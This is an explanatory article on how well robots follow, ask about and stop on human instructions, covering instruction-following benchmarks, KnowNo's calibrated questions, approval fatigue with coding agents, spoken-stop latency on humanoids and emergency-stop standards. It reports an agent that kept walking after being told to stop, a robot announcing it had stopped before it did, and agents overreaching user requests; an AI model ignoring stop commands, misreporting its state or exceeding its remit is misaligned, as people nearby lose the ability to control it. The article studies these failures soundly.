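| π0 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% | 48.4% |
| FastWAM | 83.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| Motus | 73.4% | 11.3% | 26.9% | 29.8% | 36.8% |
| Lingbot-VLA | 80.9% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 46.4% | 35.2% |
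| X-VLA | 76.7% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 45.7% | 34.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 32.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 10.7% |

Six of the nine models scored zero when objects moved. One of the six, OpenVLA-OFT, had barely learned the tasks, but the other five had learned them. Choosing at random would sometimes have found the right block, so a zero suggests that the arm kept going to the place it had learned.

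π0.5, at least, was not ignoring the words. When Guo and colleagues left the instruction blank in the trained spatial scene, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 6.3%, almost exactly 1/16. (For object properties, also with 16 tasks, the rate was 9.4%, which a small sample or overlapping tasks might explain.) The sentence did select the movement, but it worked like the label on a button, and the button always sent the arm to the same place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports the same failure in more detail. Inside π0.5, attention settles on the requested object, yet the arm reaches for the spot where that object stood during training. Given a new request in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT instead followed the scene. Mutual information above zero is therefore necessary for following instructions, but it doesn't show that the robot has connected the words to the objects in front of it.

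A better language model did not fix this. The vision-language part of the fine-tuned π0.5 answered only 3 of 20 questions about the objects on the table, while Qwen3-VL, a stronger model, answered 19. But when Guo and colleagues attached Qwen3-VL to a module that generates movement and trained the two together on the object-property tasks, the combined model's intent score was 67.9% on trained tasks and 6.3% after objects moved. An owner can therefore infer little about where a robot's hand will go from how sensibly it answers questions about the kitchen.

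These results come from models fine-tuned on a narrow set of layouts. Guo and colleagues did not test whether more varied layouts would help, but they note that better instruction following has been reported for π0.7, a newer model trained on more diverse data. Doubling the demonstrations per task still left π0.5 with a gap of about 55 points between trained and reworded instructions. In their only trial on a physical robot, which was small, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with trained instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. Four of those six successes came from a single instruction, to pick up the blue cube, and the two sets of instructions were not matched for difficulty.

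### A remark about the weather

*HumanoidToolBench* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on humanoids. It tested a simulated Unitree G1, a small two-legged humanoid, running GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's VLA for humanoids. In one scene, the robot had to pick up a hammer and break two blocks of ice. It succeeded in 77 of 100 attempts with the original instruction, 70 with a paraphrase, and 84 when the instruction was "The weather is nice today". The seven-point difference between the original instruction and the sentence about the weather could easily be chance. *LangForce* (2026) also found that instructions made little difference to a model trained on simulated humanoid tabletop data. The model's average success rate over 24 tasks was 47.8% with instructions and 44.6% when it was trained and tested without them.

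Neither experiment shows what the robot would do if the instruction didn't match the task it had learned for that scene. In Jang and colleagues' training data, each scene determined its task, so the model didn't need to learn to use the instruction, and they did not test other instructions involving the ice. Fang and colleagues tested simulated arms with new but feasible requests in familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task 13.2% of the time and the old training task 60.9% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 0.4% and 78.6%. For spatial requests, removing the old target object from the scene raised the models' average success from 20% to 40%, so that object had been diverting the arm from the requested task.

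If the words do not change the behaviour, the operator can start the robot but not direct it, because any sentence would set off the same movement. The operator also loses the easiest chance to modify the action, by adding "the blue one" before the robot moves. Because the robot usually does what the operator wanted, they may not discover that their words have no effect until they ask for something unusual, which could well be when it matters most.

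A simple way to check whether a robot acts on its instructions is to give it two different ones from the same starting position. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) builds a benchmark from pairs of instructions that differ in one respect. Everything the robot senses at the start is identical within each pair, so any systematic difference in behaviour must come from the words. *InstructMove* (2026) likewise puts several feasible goals in each scene, and *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) scores following the instruction separately from completing the task. An owner could roughly repeat this test at home by asking for the blue cup, putting everything back, and asking for the red one.

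Attempts to make models listen have had mixed results. Fang and colleagues compute two movements at each step, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

*a* = *a*_without + *ω* · (*a*_with − *a*_without)

With *ω* = 1 this is the model's ordinary output, and a larger *ω* pushes the movement further in the direction the words suggest. The better version of the method raised π0.5's success on the new requests from 13.2% to 21.7%. When Guo and colleagues tried a related technique on RoboFollow, π0.5's intent score on trained tasks fell from 93.6% to 55.9% at a setting of 1.2. They suggest that when 16 tasks are possible, the movement predicted without an instruction is only a guess, so subtracting it adds noise. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) instead changes the training, with a method called task scrubbing that encourages models to attend to language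 rather than to visual cues that reveal the task.

### Robots that ask before they act

A robot that follows every word still needs to know which object a person means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton and Google DeepMind, presents KnowNo, the planner mentioned earlier that asks for help when its options are ambiguous. In the paper's example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

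KnowNo begins with a text description of the scene and the instruction. A language model proposes up to four different next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The software then asks the same model which option is right and uses the probability of each letter as that option's score. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot presents the options to a person, who picks one, supplies a missing one or halts the operation.

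The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known error rate. Developers collect *N* example cases and label the right option in each. For case *i*, they compute *κ*ᵢ = 1 − (score of the right option), which is large when the model gave the right answer little credit. They choose an acceptable error rate *ε* and sort the *κ* values from smallest to largest. The value in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, is *q̂*, and the threshold is 1 − *q̂*. For a new case *x* with right answer *y*, the set of surviving options *C*(*x*) then satisfies

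P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *ε*

Suppose a developer has nine labelled cases and accepts an error rate of 20%. The right options scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest *κ* is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. Someone then says "bring me the cup", and the model gives the blue cup 0.48, the red cup 0.35 and a glass 0.12. Both cups pass, so the robot asks which one. If the person had said "the blue cup" and the model had given it 0.93, the robot would have acted without asking.

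The 80% comes from ranking the new case's *κ* among those of the other nine. If the new case is drawn in the same way as the others, its *κ* is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The right option misses the threshold only if *κ* lands in one of the top two places, which happens at most two times in ten. The model's confidence need not be accurate for this to work, but with a poor model more options pass the threshold and the robot asks more often. A stricter target has the same effect. With an error rate of 10%, the threshold in the example falls to 0.10, and the robot asks about the glass as well.

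Real tasks take several steps. If each of three steps is 85% reliable and their errors are independent, the whole task is only about 61% reliable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so that the guarantee covers all the steps together.

### What KnowNo did on robots

| Test | Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
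|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm sorting toy food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Robot arm sorting toy food | Never asks | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | Never asks | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking made a large difference in both tests, and the share of correct plans was close to the target. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, produced the same share of correct plans in the kitchen but asked in 81% of trials. KnowNo still asked someone for help in nearly every sorting trial. Ren and colleagues had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so it might ask fewer questions in a household where people give clear instructions.

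In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time and finished the job 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. On a robot like those in RoboFollow, that assumption could fail badly. The owner might answer "the blue one" and the planner might pass on the right sentence, but the arm might still go to where the red cup used to be.

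The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the developer collected examples in tidy test kitchens and the robot works in a cluttered one, the right option may fall below the threshold half the time without anyone being warned. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that such guarantees "collapse" when the surroundings change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a less pessimistic analysis, in which how much the guarantee weakens depends on how far the pattern of errors has shifted. Starting the robot farther from obstacles, for instance, might barely weaken it. For a home robot, new furniture may matter less than a new person who phrases requests differently.

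An average success rate also doesn't distinguish between mistakes. A robot that meets an 85% target may fail 15% of the time, and choosing the wrong mug counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

### Asking about movements as well as plans

Later systems try to fix these weaknesses. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Its system samples ten possible movements from the robot's control model, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes in words. Conformal prediction then narrows down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If one outcome remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person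 to correct its movement by remote control, and it learns from the correction.

In one test, a person asked a robot arm to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, without saying which hand that was. The robot's questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a similar system without calibration. In a cup-moving task, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they watched and intervened at will, and 16% when disagreement among several control models triggered a request for help. That comparison counts a spoken question as a single step, which favors a system that asks often. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted movements. Still, the person chooses between movements the robot's controller would actually attempt, so their answer is more likely to affect what the robot does.

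*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a way to choose questions that distinguish well between objects and are easy to answer, because a confusing question can produce a wrong answer. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot's help by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every second step scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.60. One that is right 70% of the time and asks at every tenth step scores higher, at 0.7/1.1 = 0.64. This score may be reasonable for a robot that fetches socks, but it would be a bad way to choose one that handles medicine.

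### Do people keep reading the questions?

A common objection to frequent questions is that people stop thinking about them and approve everything. Most of the evidence comes from software agents, and it largely supports the objection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. However, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*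 (2026) also described growing less careful and clicking through familiar prompts.

Fewer prompts may not be enough to fix this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some were asked about each action. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

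Answering a system's clarifying questions can also make people trust it too much. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who had answered a language model's questions agreed with its faulty responses 66% of the time, compared with 57% for those who had not. They also noticed fewer of the errors, 40% compared with 50%. A person who has just answered a robot's question about which cup to pick up may likewise pay less attention to which one it takes.

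There is little direct evidence from robots. In a laundry sorting study, *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors* (2025), people reacted less strongly each time their partner, Laundrobot, put clothes in the wrong basket, but they were responding to mistakes, not requests for approval. People would probably tire of a robot's questions too, though a physical mistake may be easier to notice than a bad line of code.

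Fatigue would also weaken KnowNo's guarantee, which assumes that people answer correctly. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases, as it did in the kitchen, and a tired owner answers one in ten questions wrongly, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to about 78%.

The form of the question probably matters. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval and 3% of its individual requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, but it does show that approval is not always automatic. KnowNo's questions have a further advantage, because people have to choose an answer to "the blue cup or the red one?" and can't just say yes.

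KnowNo does not account for how much harm an action could do. It has the robot ask when the options are close in probability, so a robot that is 95% confident its owner wants a full cup of hot coffee will carry it past a toddler without asking. People have limited patience for questions, so a designer would do better to have the robot ask about the coffee than about which of two clean cups to fetch.

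## Changing or stopping a humanoid's task by speech

A robot can ask which cup its owner wants before it sets off, but the owner may change their mind or notice a toddler once the robot is walking. Many robots cannot take in a new request at that point. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) observe in *VITA-E* that vision-language-action models (VLAs) are typically designed for a single instruction, given at the start and left unchanged. Even robots designed for interaction often have to finish the current step before they process the next request.

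*HODAgent*, published in August 2026, addresses this problem on a Unitree G1. It is the system whose humanoid set out to wave to a person in black.

### A robot that listens while it walks

The software has four modules that run independently. The Env-Interactor receives speech together with the latest camera image and the status of the current task. Its model, which handles audio, images and text, chooses one of four responses: answer without moving, start the planner, interrupt the current task and replan, or ignore the input. The Planner, a vision-language model, divides a goal into subtasks and picks one or two actions at a time. The Executor sends these actions to the robot and tracks their progress. The Memory module records what the robot has finished and what remains, so the robot can resume after an interruption.

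Below these modules, a motion planner converts each action into a timed command, which the whole-body controller carries out. A request to walk a distance *d* at speed *s* becomes a command that lasts about *d*/*s* seconds, after which the robot idles briefly and settles.

People can talk to the robot without halting it because the Env-Interactor runs during movement. In one episode, a user asked for a joke while the robot was walking towards a person in pink, and the robot told one about computers and kept walking. The Env-Interactor must therefore classify each sentence as small talk, a correction or a demand to stop. It is instructed to ignore unclear input and ask the person to repeat it. That is reasonable for a joke, but if the unclear word was "stop", the robot would continue its task while asking the person to repeat it.

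### "Stop approaching me!"

In the logged episode, the robot had completed its third half-metre move when the person in black said "Stop approaching me!" The Planner and Executor continued the approach while the Env-Interactor processed the sentence, and 1.46 seconds after the request the robot began moving forward another 0.3 metres. The Env-Interactor gave the Planner a new goal, "stop moving", and the Planner issued a stop action. The approach ended, and the robot never waved.

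The module that receives a spoken stop request interprets it and passes it to the Planner rather than stopping the robot directly. The Planner then sends a stop action through the Executor to the robot's controller, where it can cut short a movement already in progress. The log doesn't record whether the 0.3-metre move ran to its end or when the robot came to rest, but the full delay must have been longer than 1.46 seconds because the robot was still starting a new movement at that point.

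HODAgent's design may make such late movements more likely. It can prepare the next plan while the current movement is finishing, so the robot doesn't stand idle between moves. This makes walking smoother but removes pauses in which a stop request could reach the Planner in time.

The robot's spoken reply was an unreliable sign of what it was doing. The Env-Interactor generated "I've stopped my task" in the same output that gave the Planner its new goal, before the Planner had issued the stop. Anyone who stepped closer after hearing the reply would have been relying on a prediction that the robot would stop.

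The log also shows the Env-Interactor departing from its instructions, which call for "interrupt and replan" when someone wants to stop an active task. It instead chose the response meant for a stop command when no task is active. The robot stopped anyway, and *HODAgent* does not explain the choice. If the Env-Interactor had made a worse error, such as treating the sentence as conversation, the robot would have continued its approach.

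The person who stopped the robot was not the user who had sent it. The Env-Interactor's instructions include no check on who is speaking, so a bystander has the same authority as the user. This works well for stopping the robot, because the person in its path has the most reason to object. Letting anyone change the task is riskier, since a passer-by in a shop could redirect the robot as easily as the user could.

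### Missed stops and late stops

The physical tests included several that bear on interruption, with ten trials of each.

| Test on the physical G1 | Passed |
|---|---|
| Halt and return to a stable stand | 9 of 10 |
| Speak correctly when spoken to | 9 of 10 |
| Speak while carrying out a movement | 7 of 10 |
| Follow a spoken correction during movement | 6 of 10 |

With only ten trials, nine passes are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100%, and six passes with one from about 26% to 88%. To pass the halt test, the robot had to stop its motion and recover its stance without a safety violation. *HODAgent* gives no time limit for stopping, so a late stop could count as a pass. It also doesn't report whether, in the one failure, the robot missed the request, stopped late or lost its footing.

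Corrections failed more often than halts, which makes sense because the robot has to stop or finish the old movement and then work out which part of the plan still applies. The G1's built-in microphone did not always capture what people said. The researchers also name interrupting one action and switching to the next as important sources of error.

The simulated evaluation was larger but provides less evidence about stopping. Only 15 of its 164 cases included an interruption, and these have no separate score. HODAgent succeeded in 91.5% of all cases with the better of two language models, but a robot that failed every case with an interruption could still have reached 90.9% (149 of 164).

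In one pair of simulated episodes, a simulated user asked a robot walking to the entrance of a reception hall to stop and wait for permission to continue. HODAgent cancelled the walk, waited, and resumed when the user asked. The comparison system, ReAct, chooses each action from the current request, what it observes and the result of its last action. It used the same language model and received the same message, but it kept walking to the entrance and only then confirmed that it had stopped.

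Both systems passed the rule-based task check because both had reached their destinations. Only an AI judge of service quality marked ReAct down for ignoring the user's command to stop, so a benchmark that scored only task completion would not have penalized it.

### How far a robot travels after "stop"

The distance has two parts. Until the stop takes effect, the robot keeps walking at its speed *v*. If it then slows at a constant rate *a*, it needs *v*/*a* seconds to come to rest and averages half its original speed, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

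*d* = *v* · (*t*_recognition + *t*_cancellation + *t*_chunk) + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *t*_recognition is the time to recognise and interpret the words, *t*_cancellation the time to cancel the task and get the stop to the controller, and *t*_chunk whatever remains of the current action chunk if the software cannot interrupt it.

*HODAgent* reports neither a walking speed nor a braking rate, so this example assumes a slow walk of 0.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s². With a delay of 1.5 seconds, close to the logged 1.46, the robot travels 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 metres before it begins to brake. Braking adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 metres, so the robot stops after about 0.88 metres. That could bring the robot from a comfortable distance to within reach of a person.

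Most of this distance comes from the delay. Braking twice as hard would save 6 centimetres, while halving the delay would save 37. A two-legged robot that brakes too hard can also topple forwards. Constant braking is a simplification, because in practice the robot would need at least another step or two to stop.

Longer chunks increase the delay. The table below shows the worst case, which adds a full chunk to the 1.5 seconds. If the cancellation arrives at a random moment, about half a chunk remains on average.

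| Movement that has to finish first | Total delay | Distance before braking | Distance to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the stop cuts in at once | 1.5 s | 0.75 m | 0.88 m |
| 16 actions at 20 a second (0.8 s) | 2.3 s | 1.15 m | 1.28 m |
| A half-metre walking command (1 s) | 2.5 s | 1.25 m | 1.38 m |
| 100 actions at 50 a second (2 s) | 3.5 s | 1.75 m | 1.88 m |

These figures exclude the person's own delay. Noticing the problem and speaking could easily take a second, which adds another half a metre.

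The robot moved less far towards the person in black than the formula suggests. It had already completed its third move, and the only move it started afterwards was 0.3 metres long, so it came at most about 0.3 metres closer. Short commands limit how far the robot travels even when the software is slow, provided that the stop arrives before the Planner sends another command.

### A second model that waits for interruptions

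Giving the stop request a more direct route can also shorten the delay. Liu and colleagues run two copies of the same model on a Fourier GR2 humanoid, one to carry out the task and one to listen. When the listening copy recognises a stop request, it outputs a special halt marker. The software then breaks off the other copy's stream of movements and sends the robot a final halt command. This skips the separate planning step used in HODAgent, but it requires running two large models at once.

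In the tests, the robot obeyed all 30 spoken stop commands and switched tasks on request in 28 of 30 trials. In the two failures, the model misclassified the new request as conversation, so it answered out loud without changing what the robot was doing.

Liu and colleagues describe the stop as instant, but they did not measure how long it took or how far the robot moved. The only delay they report is for spoken answers, which averaged 2.26 seconds. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s would cover 1.13 metres in that time. The halt marker comes first in the model's output, so a stop may well be faster than an answer. The tests only involved the GR2 picking up a can and putting a toy in a basket, so they don't show how the method would work on a walking robot.

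Before fine-tuning, the model never responded correctly to a stop request. The researchers fine-tuned it on recordings of tasks with requests such as "Stop!" inserted at random points, and it then responded correctly every time. A robot that talks fluently may therefore not respond correctly to "stop" unless its developers have trained it to. The fine-tuned model recognised that a task was complete only 60% of the time, so a person might need to stop it even when nothing has gone wrong.

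Changing the task can also cause movements that nobody asked for. When Liu and colleagues' robot switches tasks, it first returns to its starting pose by reversing the movements it has just made. That path was clear when the robot first moved along it, but the person who interrupted may have reached into it since.

*End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) combines speech and movement in a single model that accepts interruptions while it acts. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a simpler system for a robot arm. A new command reaches the planner only if it ends with the word "execute", whereas "STOP" on its own halts the arm until the user says "OKAY". Three people each spoke 30 commands, and the system detected the stop word in every trial.

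A robot can react to a fixed word before a language model has processed the rest of the sentence. It could pause as soon as it detects "stop" and then interpret what the person wanted. If detection took 0.3 seconds, the robot in the example would stop moving after about 28 centimetres instead of 88. It would also pause when someone said "don't stop", but an unnecessary pause usually does little harm.

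### Boundaries between skills

A person who is in no hurry to change a task could wait until the robot finishes its current action. HomeBody, which Huh and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech released in September 2026, has clear breaks between actions. A general vision-language model, GPT Astra, chooses from a library of skills such as navigating, picking, placing and opening a drawer. After each skill, the model receives the outcome and decides what to do next.

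According to *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, the model sends the pick-up skill a point in the camera image and a choice of hand. It sends the navigation skill a destination on the map and a point to face. An operator who saw these requests could understand and correct them, unlike the latent vectors that some planners send to the motion layer.

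The end of a skill is often a good time to change the task. The robot has usually stopped moving, the software has the result of the last action, and the model takes seconds to choose the next one anyway. In one of Huh and colleagues' two kitchen tasks, a person tells the robot to gather the coffee bags and throw away the spoiled milk and orange juice. If the person said "keep the juice" just after the robot had put down a coffee bag, the model could choose its next actions accordingly without interrupting any movement.

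But the boundaries can be far apart. A five-metre walk at 0.5 m/s takes ten seconds. HODAgent's half-metre moves would divide it into ten parts, while a single navigation skill might reach no boundary until the robot arrived. According to 雷峰网, the picking skill can try a different grasp or move the robot to a new standing position before it reports a failure, so one "pick" may contain several attempts. In part of Huh and colleagues' video of the robot taking an object from a drawer, each second of footage covers 14 seconds of real movement.

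Stopping between skills can also leave a task in an awkward state. If the owner cancels just after the robot has picked up a carton, the robot can easily stop, but it still has to put the carton somewhere suitable, which matters more if the carton is leaking. Doing so may take two or three more skills.

HomeBody's robot pauses while the model selects a skill, then moves again whether or not the person has finished speaking. In IHMC's step-by-step mode, by contrast, the robot waits for its operator. To give people enough opportunity to modify the task, a system like HomeBody would have to check for new speech between skills, and perhaps wait briefly before actions that are hard to undo. People would still be limited to combinations of existing skills. For example, 雷峰网 says the model cannot make the robot wipe a table reliably if nobody has built a wiping skill.

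Huh and colleagues demonstrate recovery from failure, in which the model revises its next decision after an action goes wrong. In their other task, someone asks for medicine they have forgotten, and the robot finds the right drawer using images it saved while exploring the kitchen. Each task follows from a single request at the start, so the demonstrations don't test whether a person could change the task at a boundary or stop a skill halfway through.

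*EmbodiedBrain* (2026) divides the work similarly on another G1. GPT-6 Astra marks a destination on an overhead map, a route planner finds a path that avoids obstacles, and a separate controller follows it. If a person changed the destination during the walk, the robot would keep following the old path until a new one replaced it. Changes that can wait can take effect between skills, but a robot also needs a way to stop in the middle of a skill.

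### How ready current models are

In the survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, researchers from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal say operators should be able to halt a task instantly and never be locked out. They assessed 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in a few areas rather than in all of them.

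These criteria cover much more than interruption, including perception, computing hardware and the cost of integration, so the overall result doesn't show how many models a person can interrupt in real time or how many stay responsive throughout a task. It does suggest that a factory should not assume either ability just because a model performs well on standard tasks. The researchers used language models to help make the judgements, applied the criteria conservatively and checked the results against experts.

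A buyer would have to test the complete robot, with its microphones and controller, in the place where it will work, because a rating of the language model alone would not show how the robot will respond to interruptions. HODAgent and ReAct ran on the same language model and received interruptions in the same way, but only one of them stopped in the reception-hall episode.

### Why a spoken stop cannot be the safety function

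A machine's safety stop needs to work within a known time and have a very low, known failure rate. Speech systems for humanoids do not yet meet either requirement. *HODAgent* states that its evidence does not establish a hard real-time guarantee (a firm upper limit on delay) and leaves a fuller analysis of delays to future work.

A spoken stop is also not fail-safe. If the microphone misses the word, or the model mistakes it for conversation, the Planner receives no new goal and the robot continues its task. By contrast, engineers design safety-rated stops so that a fault in the stop channel halts the machine.

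It would take many more trials to show that a robot reliably obeys spoken stop requests. If a robot obeys *n* requests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With the GR2's 30 successes, that rate could be almost 10%. To show that fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real emergencies, with background noise, children's voices and people who scream instead of saying "stop". A new version of the model might respond differently, so the manufacturer would have reason to repeat the trials after every update.

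A spoken stop is still useful. The person in black had probably not been given a button, and his voice was the quickest means he had. People will shout at a robot that worries them regardless of the instructions in the manual, so designers should make the robot respond as well as it can. They can also limit its speed near people. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and the same braking as before, a robot would have to walk no faster than about 0.19 m/s to stop within 30 centimetres. A speed limit only helps when the robot stops late, though. If the robot misses the request altogether, it will keep going until it finishes the task or something else stops it.

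## Emergency stops for a robot that can fall

When a robot misses a shouted "stop", a person can still use the emergency stop, which on most machines is a red button on a yellow background. ISO 13850, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, specifies how it must work. One human action must be enough to trigger it. It must override every other command and stay in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The stop must also not create new hazards, which is easy to ensure on a lathe but hard on a robot that balances on two feet.

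A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines. It defines three categories of stop, which differ in when the motors lose power.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | An arm bolted to the floor | A humanoid on two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays put | Topples or folds up |
| 1 | Stays on while the machine stops, then goes off | Slows down, then the brakes clamp | Stays safe only if it first reaches a pose it can hold without power |
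| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | Holds its position under power | Stands and keeps balancing |

Both standards restrict an emergency stop to category 0 or 1, because a motor with power can still move and someone may be about to put a hand into the machine. For a humanoid, this rules out standing still, the most natural way to stop. The robot's balance controller has to keep running while it stands, so this is a category 2 stop. To meet the rule without falling, the robot has to get down to the floor or onto a support before it loses power.

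### Why cutting power works for an arm

The joints of an industrial arm usually have brakes that springs push shut and electric current holds open. When the current stops, the brakes close, so a pressed stop button, a severed cable and a power cut all stop the arm. The arm then needs no power or software to hold its position, and the bolts in the floor keep it from tipping over.

A humanoid isn't bolted down like a fixed arm, so an emergency stop can make it fall. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, point out that braking every joint and switching off, the conventional safe state for a fixed arm, does not necessarily make a humanoid safe. They advise engineers to assume that a locked pose is unstable. A robot with locked joints has only two small feet to stand on, and if it stops in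 the middle of a step, its weight may not be over either foot. If the joints have no brakes, the legs fold when the power is cut.

Most existing robot standards cover only machines with a fixed or statically stable base, meaning one that stays upright when switched off. The only exception Prather and Keller found is R15.08-1, an American standard for industrial mobile robots that doesn't exclude legs. Its stability tests cover robots that tip because their load is too heavy or too far out, but not robots that fall because their motors shut off.

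### How hard and how fast a humanoid falls

The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's report is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. They don't give the height of its centre of mass, so suppose it is 0.9 m, or 55% of the robot's height, which is roughly where a person's is. If the centre of mass drops to floor level, the fall releases

*E* = *mgh* = 66 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 580 joules

which is as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from almost six metres. In reality the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still some 10 cm above the floor, which brings the figure to about 520 joules. A 23 kg load carried at the same height would add another 200 or so.

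For the speed of the fall, treat the robot as an inverted pendulum, with all its mass at one point on top of a stiff, weightless rod that pivots at the floor. If *θ* is the lean from the vertical, then

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*g*/*h*) sin *θ*

For small angles, a robot that starts at rest with a lean of *θ*₀ reaches the angle *θ* after

*t* = √(*h*/*g*) · arcosh(*θ*/*θ*₀)

With *θ*₀ = 2° and *θ* = 45°, this gives 0.303 × 3.81 = 1.15 seconds. The full equation gives 1.16 seconds, so the small-angle approximation adds very little error here. The robot hits the floor about 0.2 seconds later.

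The robot falls slowly at first, taking 0.7 seconds to tip from 2 to 10 degrees, then less than half a second to tip from 10 to 45. A person who notices the lean only at 10 degrees and takes a quarter of a second to react barely has time to step back.

Several of these assumptions are crude. A real robot's mass is spread along its body, which slows the fall to about 1.3 seconds if the spread is even. A robot with locked joints and 10 cm of flat foot in front of its ankles would also have to lean more than 6 degrees before it began to tip, so the 2 degrees should be read as 2 degrees past the balance point. Other factors could make the fall faster. A walking robot is already moving when it loses power, and a robot whose knees buckle may hit the ground sooner than one that topples rigidly, though friction in the gears would slow the buckling by an amount that depends on the design. The energy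 of the fall is much the same either way.

A robot that topples stiffly can also hit someone who is not close to it. Prather and Keller illustrate this with a circular danger zone whose radius equals the robot's height, stretched in the direction of movement, though they don't propose it as a rule. For the average robot, the circle covers more than eight square metres. If the robot's mass is spread evenly, its head would reach the edge of the circle at about 7 metres per second.

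Pressing the emergency stop will not halt a fall once it has begun. It may make the fall worse, because a robot that still has power can take a step, pull in its arms or twist away from someone.

### Several ways to halt

Prather and Keller include a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. It is one of several example scales the group offers to future standards committees. The last column below adds what each level would depend on.

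| Level | What the robot does | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power everywhere at once | Nothing |
| 1 | Uses brakes to take the energy out of its motion | Brakes |
| 2 | Curls up to cover less floor and shield its dangerous edges, whatever is around it | Power and joint control for a few moments |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can | Power, sensors, planning and balance |
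| 3-1 | Does the same even after its main power source fails | All of these and a reserve of power |
| 4 | Holds itself at all times so that a collapse would miss people | Continuous knowledge of where people are |

The higher levels are safer for bystanders but need more of the robot to be working. A level 0 stop works even if the computer has crashed, whereas a level 3 stop needs the cameras and the planner, and a problem with either may be why someone pressed the button. From level 3 upwards, designers make the emergency stop partly dependent on the robot's AI to get a softer landing.

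The same difficulty affects every category 1 stop on a biped, because the robot has to use its balance software to get down when that software may be faulty. Engineers can limit the damage with a separate safety controller that cuts the power after a fixed time. If the robot is on the floor by then, the cut is harmless. If it is still flailing, the cut makes it fall but also ends the flailing. A short wait is safer for someone whose hand is caught in the robot's elbow, but someone standing beside the robot is safer if it has time to sit down.

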